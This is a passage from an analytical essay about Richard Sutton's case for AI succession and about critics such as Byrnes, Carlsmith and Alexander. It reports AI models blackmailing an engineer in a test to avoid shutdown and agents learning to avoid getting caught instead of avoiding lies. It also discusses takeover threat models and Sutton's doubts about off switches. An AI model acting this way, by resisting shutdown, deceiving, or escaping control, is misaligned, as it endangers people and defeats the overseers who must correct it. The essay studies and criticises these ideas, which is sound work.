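Today's language models seem to be an exception. They learn by predicting human writing and then produce similar writing, so they pick up a good deal of human decency. Byrnes accepts their apparent niceness as real but limited evidence about them, though he doesn't think it carries over to the agents Sutton has in mind. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicts that future AI will be of a different type and, without some conceptual breakthrough, not even "slightly nice". He is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he thinks developers have a wider target to hit.

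Byrnes put the case more generally in February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. He sees two explanations that work in practice. The AI may imitate skilled humans, who are mostly not ruthless, or it may have goals and search for whatever actions achieve them, which he calls consequentialism. Such a search turns even harmless goals into ruthless ones. For example, an agent meant to learn that lying is bad learns instead that getting caught is bad.

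Byrnes concludes that language models will never become superintelligent if they keep depending on imitation, and that some other kind of AI will. If developers find a way to take language models far beyond human data, he argues, they will have to use consequentialism, which will make the models ruthless. He thought continued dependence on imitation was more likely. Language models have since found original results in mathematics, so the other possibility now deserves more weight than he gave it.

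A reader of the post pointed out that humans are also consequentialists who pursue goals and invent things, yet social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A language model that had absorbed those instincts from human writing might keep them as it learned to invent. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box. He thinks they could make real progress only by choosing which new ideas to keep based on their consequences. Over the centuries, he argued, this selection would erase the influence of the original human writing. He may be right about thousands of years without human contact, but developers could retrain or replace their models long before then.

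Experiments on how well trained-in values generalize have had mixed results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had earlier found that AIs from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent such behavior. Training older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misconduct on one such test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, also helped when combined with stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on cases very similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, as one would expect if the models had learned the cases and not the principle.

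Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained each of two models on documents about a different description of how it should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to shape a model's character, but it also means that alignment training alone does not determine which values a model learns.

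These findings don't test Byrnes's argument directly, because he is writing about agents that get nearly all their tendencies from reinforcement learning, while the Claude models start from an enormous amount of human writing. The findings don't help Sutton much either. The most promising results on giving an AI human values come from the kind of system he considers a poor route to intelligence, and he plans to rely less on human data.

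### Are we treating AIs as "the other"?

Sutton has complained that people judge future AIs unfairly before they have met any: "They don't even exist yet. And already we're worried." He asked whether the threat comes from the AIs themselves or whether people project it onto them as "the other", assuming that strangers will be terrible and refuse to cooperate.

Byrnes replied that Sutton readily predicts what future AIs will be able to do. In his chapter with Silver, Sutton bases those predictions on the AIs' algorithms, and Byrnes thinks that is the right way to predict their motives too. Byrnes also returned to the example of Europeans arriving in the Americas. Many Native Americans helped the newcomers and allied with them, but the Europeans later broke their treaties, so suspicion would have served the Native Americans better. The example shows that fear of strangers can be justified,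 but whether fear of AI is justified depends on the technical argument.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the worry about "othering" more seriously in an essay from his series on otherness and control. He is answering the economist Robin Hanson and doesn't mention Sutton. Hanson thinks something like prejudice makes people fear AIs more than they fear future humans. He argues that human values will also change enormously, and that AIs will develop inside the human economy, under its laws and incentives.

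Carlsmith defends the people Hanson accuses, saying that Yudkowsky and others like him generally care about the welfare of AIs and don't mind that they are made of silicon. Carlsmith argues that some differences do justify fear, such as a neighbor's willingness to commit murder. He also thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs that fit into the economy will have humanlike values, and takes for granted that laws will still protect humans when AIs hold most of the hard power. The same doubt applies to Sutton's hope for cooperation.

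But Carlsmith agrees with Hanson that caring about the future could give us a reason to control our descendants. We would have such a reason if human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants built a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection. Most people would recoil from that kind of control. Carlsmith gives little weight to the fact that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us, because nearly any creature is glad to have the values it has. He would ask instead whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would approve of ours. Aristotle might, if someone could explain to him why slavery is wrong. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and he thinks alignment researchers should too.

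A reader of the essay added that AIs might not band together against humans, just as intelligent people could overpower everyone else but have never thought of themselves as a team. Another answered that if none of the AIs cared about humans, the result might look much the same to humans whether or not the AIs were united.

### What would make a successor worth having

Some successionists would accept brilliant successors that were indifferent to humans, because they value something more general than human life. One LessWrong writer, arguing against successionism as a whole, considers what it would mean to maximize the values usually proposed. Complexity, by one standard mathematical definition, is greatest when everything is random. Entropy is greatest in a thin, spread-out gas, and its opposite is greatest in a universe frozen at absolute zero. The writer thinks "intelligence" seems a better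 candidate only because nobody can define it precisely enough to see what its maximum would look like. The successionist writer Daniel Faggella coined his own term, "potentia", instead of using an existing one.

The same writer imagines someone offering to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more varied than real ones. A person who loves the forest can list things they like about it, but might not recognize what was missing from the replacement until the forest was gone.

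Several readers thought the parable unfair. One described a forest that really would be better, with trees the size of redwoods, walkways high above the ground, glowing mushrooms and no ticks, which people could prefer for the same reasons they like forests now. Similarly, someone might one day know an AI so kind, wise and poetic that they would rather have it as an heir than have a child. Another reader felt no closer to humans ten thousand years from now than to AIs of that time, and expected neither to share the reader's values.

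These replies refute the claim that no AI could be a worthy successor. They help Sutton less, because he hasn't said what he values in a universe of designed minds. If he values only intelligence or design, he faces the same difficulty as the other successionists. If he values kindness and wisdom, he needs a reason to expect the AIs to have them.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks what it would take for the things we value to survive AI succession. He is responding to the Google cofounder Larry Page and a movement called effective accelerationism, and doesn't name Sutton. In his optimistic story, AIs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, and have their own art, politics and philosophy. In his pessimistic one, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips. He expects an outcome between the two.

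Alexander would first want to know that the successors were conscious. He hopes any mind able to outcompete humans would be conscious, but perhaps only a few kinds of information processing produce consciousness. He would also prefer many distinct individuals to a single hive mind. Any goal gives an AI a reason to study physics, but music may be an accident of the human brain, and an AI built ruthlessly for one purpose might have no music.

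Sutton counts augmented humans among the possible successors, but Alexander doubts that they would last. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the same program playing alone. Now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any period in which cyborgs outperform AIs to end before people can really merge with them. Chess is a narrow test, but if he is right, augmentation would keep humans in power only briefly.

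Alexander would object to AIs replacing humanity by force even if they were conscious and made art. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than humans and have hopes and dreams of their own, but he thinks even Page would want humanity to fight back. Alexander bases his objection on rights to life, liberty and property, not simply on a preference for his own species. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace anyone by force, but he doesn't expect such AIs to appear by default.

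## How Sutton has answered his critics

Sutton has answered his critics mostly in interviews and at conferences. His only documented exchange with an alignment researcher took place on X in April 2025. He has said much more about control, entitlement and extinction than about how anyone could make an AI care whether people live or die.

### The exchange with Byrnes

Byrnes ended his critique, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, by demanding that Sutton and Silver either write a reward function that stands up to scrutiny or retitle their chapter to warn readers that the AIs it describes may murder them. On 25 April 2025, Byrnes added links to Sutton's reply on X and to his own thread responding to it.

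The added line doesn't summarize what either man wrote. In the rest of the post, Byrnes still argues that the plan in the chapter will fail, so Sutton's reply evidently did not persuade him to withdraw his objection.

Byrnes's post also reports that Sutton denies "arguing in favor of human extinction". Byrnes accepts this and concludes that Sutton is "mistaken rather than omnicidal". But the denial is only about what Sutton wants. It doesn't answer Byrnes's technical objection, because an agent learns from the reward function its programmers write, whatever they hope it will do.

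Byrnes thinks Silver has done somewhat better. Silver has said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and he told a podcast that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes still found Silver's ideas careless compared with the work Silver put into AlphaGo.

### Patel's objections

Patel, an interviewer rather than an alignment researcher, pressed Sutton on succession that September. He had accepted the four-step argument but doubted that thinking of AIs as part of humanity should make anyone comfortable. Nazis were human too, Patel said, and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He also worried that AIs could gain great power very quickly while people still didn't fully understand them.

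Sutton replied that most people lack influence anyway and that the state of the world is "pretty bad". This would be a reasonable answer to the complaint that succession would take away ordinary people's control over the world, but Patel's complaint was different. People with no say in who rules them still have good reason to care who does, and a bad present justifies a change only if the change is likely to be an improvement. Sutton also didn't address the speed of the change.

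When Patel brought up the Bolshevik Revolution, Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good. But he wanted them to avoid feeling entitled, as if things should always go well for humans because they were here first. He asked how much control one species on one planet should have. He said people should work on their own lives and families, which they can control far better than the universe. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because others will want something different, which will lead to conflict.

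This is a fair warning to anyone with a detailed plan for the next million years, but Patel had asked only that the change be good for humans, and a great many futures would satisfy him. People also can't separate their local goals from the larger question. A father who wants only to see his children grow up needs the AIs to let them live. Sutton made his charge of aggression only against people who want to steer the future, but it also applies to a company that builds a superintelligence without asking everyone else.

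Patel then compared AIs to children. He said parents shouldn't decide that their son will be president and their daughter will run Intel, but they should give both good values in case they become powerful. Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Patel didn't think so, but he said that parents teach honesty without first settling what true morality is, and that an AI could likewise learn to be honest and to refuse harmful requests.

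Sutton's question is a good one for anyone who talks about "human values" as if everyone had the same ones. It doesn't affect Byrnes's argument, because Byrnes sets aside cases where people's wishes are confused or contradictory. He focuses on an AI that is waiting for a chance to kill its programmers and users, and people with very different values can agree that this would be bad.

After Patel's explanation, Sutton accepted the general idea of teaching principles, though he predicted that children would keep developing values that seem strange to their parents. The two men therefore disagreed less about the aim than their earlier exchanges suggest. Neither explained how to teach principles to a reinforcement learning agent, which lacks the social drives that make children teachable.

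### Voluntary change and the limits of control

In the same answer, Sutton said that people should seek change that is "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. If he means that humanity as a whole must agree to succession, he has conceded much of what his critics want, because people could refuse and succession would no longer be inevitable. He would also need a way to find out what people want, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that most of them have no influence.

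He may mean only that nobody should force individuals to merge with AIs or take orders from them. Power could still pass to AIs over time as some people chose to rely on them, and the rest would have no veto. This reading fits the four steps better, but under it, people who declined to take part would have little protection and would still have to live in a world that AIs run. Sutton did not tell Patel which he meant.

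Sutton had already made his point about limited control on 9 August 2024, when he appeared on The Trajectory, the podcast of the successionist writer Faggella, in an episode called "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Faggella was a sympathetic host, but he doesn't regard all successions as equally good. Landymore writes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Faggella wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", and on his podcast he asks how to ensure that life beyond humanity goes well.

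The title is true in the sense that no one has ever steered history as a whole. But people have controlled some very important parts of it. They eradicated smallpox, for example, without a world government or any agreement about humanity's purpose. Limited control is a reason to be modest about long-range plans, but it doesn't mean people would lose nothing by giving up the control they have.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, devoted a critical episode to the interview that same month. No reply was found.

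### Off switches, DNA and extinction

Sutton was blunter with David A. Price, who interviewed him for a Wall Street Journal essay on people in AI whom Price calls the "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Price had first noticed Sutton's views on X, where Sutton asked why AIs that became smarter than people shouldn't also become more powerful if they could. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, from October 2025, reproduces passages in which Sutton again compares AIs to children. He asks whether parents would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing, and complains that people assume they should be able to control AIs.

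No decent parent would want a button that turns off their child. But parents have good reason to expect that their child will care about other people, and a child who turns out badly still has only one body and faces police and courts. An AI that could copy itself and outplan its makers would be much more dangerous. Sutton's question still deserves an answer, because turning off an AI might wrong it if AIs can suffer, but the question doesn't show that building such an AI without a way to stop it would be safe.

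Byrnes doesn't want to depend on an off switch either. He calls it "a bad plan" to let AIs have murderous motives and count on unplugging them, because this would turn increasingly competent agents into adversaries. In 2015, Sutton gave a similar warning about superintelligent slaves. But Byrnes wants to give AIs better motives before they become powerful, while Sutton questions whether we should want to control them at all.

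That position also conflicts with the chapter Sutton had published with Silver a few months earlier. The chapter described a way to build an AI that users could steer "reliably towards arbitrary user-desired behaviours", as Byrnes quotes it, and to correct the AI's reward when it went wrong. Sutton could say that some AIs should be tools and others free, a distinction he had drawn in Toronto. He would then have to say which kind the chapter's agents are, and when an agent should stop being correctable.

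Price also asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA" and that most species eventually go extinct. He said humans are the most interesting part of the universe now, but he could imagine a time when they no longer were. Slashdot quotes him as saying "I think it would be OK" if people were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could".

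Sutton's answer is conditional, and he did not say that the condition holds or that he hopes it will. It is still hard to reconcile with Byrnes's charitable reading from April, which supposed that Sutton would risk extinction because he saw no alternative except dictatorship. Here Sutton accepts extinction for a different reason, that the universe might be better off. Extinction can still be a loss on this view, but people would have to bear it for the sake of something other than their own freedom.

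The condition also depends on a standard for judging universes. Landymore finds a similar flaw in the whole group that Price describes. Its members treat humanity as expendable, yet assume that intelligent beings play an important part in the cosmos. The problem is worse for Sutton, because a month earlier he had asked Patel whether any universal values exist. If none do, it's unclear what would make one universe the best, or why people should die for it. If some do, developers could try to teach them to AIs.

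### Who benefits from fear of AI?

Sutton also questions where the fear comes from. At the conference in Shanghai on 11 September 2025, he called it exaggerated and accused "certain organizations and people that benefit from it" of stirring it up. The Shanghai Municipal Government's report does not name them. It adds that he blamed public fear partly on the politicization of AI, which he linked to rivalry between countries and to worries about bias, jobs and extinction.

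He had made a related argument in June at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to a blog summary, *richard sutton baai2025* (2025), he compared calls to control AI with calls to control people and said that both come from fear and an "us versus them" mentality. In the abstract of his Los Angeles talk, Sutton treats fear and safety as a single basis for centralized control, one that people should avoid.

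Some people probably do benefit. A large AI company might welcome safety rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, and a politician might use the threat of AI to gain power. But many people, including those who sell AI, also profit from playing down the danger. The argument has the same weakness as Kulveit's account of why successionism appeals to AI developers, since a claim can be true even if the people spreading it gain from it. It also fits Byrnes poorly, since he describes his work on reinforcement learning agents as "a bit of a lonely pursuit" and invited Sutton and Silver to discuss it with him.

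### What he has said about alignment itself

Sutton came closest to a general answer to the alignment objection at the Toronto conference in 2023. He argued that people have different goals and still find ways to live together, so AIs could have their own goals too, and alignment between humans and AIs "doesn't need to be flawless", in Rifat's paraphrase. He considered it unnecessary to presume that letting AIs set their own goals would be catastrophic. His argument is a sensible reply to anyone who demands that AIs share every human goal. But Byrnes asks for something closer to the minimum that people expect from their neighbors, and he argues that Sutton's agents wouldn't meet it.

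On the same panel, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said history contains almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he wanted to develop approaches that avoid dominance. Yet humans have wiped out many species, usually without wanting them gone, and Byrnes fears this sort of indifference more than hatred. People in New Zealand, for example, hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction for food within about two centuries of arriving.

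Sutton does worry about hidden goals, but as a danger to AIs. He told Patel that a digital mind might send out copies of itself to learn about new subjects, then try to absorb what they had learned. That information could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that would change or destroy the mind, and he expected this to become a big concern. He thus accepts that even a very capable AI may struggle to identify another AI's real goals, and people overseeing an AI more capable than themselves would presumably struggle more.

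Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, has made the question more practical. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders describe agents that keep learning for as long as they run. Sutton argues that the world is vastly more complex than any mind or simulation, so an agent will always meet things that nobody prepared it for. He says developers keep a language model's knowledge correct by checking it and then freezing the model. His agents would never be frozen, so a safety test passed in January might be a poor guide to the same agent's behavior in June.

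Sutton wants these agents to keep themselves coherent instead of "drifting off into crazy land". That would help correct errors in an agent's beliefs, but an agent can have accurate, well-organized beliefs and no concern for people. The interviewers, who work for a venture capital firm, did not ask about safety or alignment. When one of them suggested that humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded, Sutton said, "I don't think that's true at all", and predicted a more exciting and interesting world for people. He gave no reason to expect that the agents would want such a world. Javed thinks it could be possible within five to ten years to run a trillion-parameter mind on 20 watts, and Sutton calls their larger goal "within reach".

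In these talks and interviews, Sutton neither provides the reward function that Byrnes asked for nor argues that agents don't need one that makes them care about people.

### Criticisms without a known reply

No reply from Sutton was found to Mowshowitz, who named him when objecting that people may still be able to coordinate. Sutton posts on X, however, where a short reply is easy to miss. No reply was found to Kulveit or Panickssery either, but they were writing about successionism in general, so Sutton had less reason to respond. His comment to Price about DNA comes closest to addressing Panickssery's argument, but her objection rests on a preference for her own kind, which a person can have without thinking that anything about human biology is sacred.
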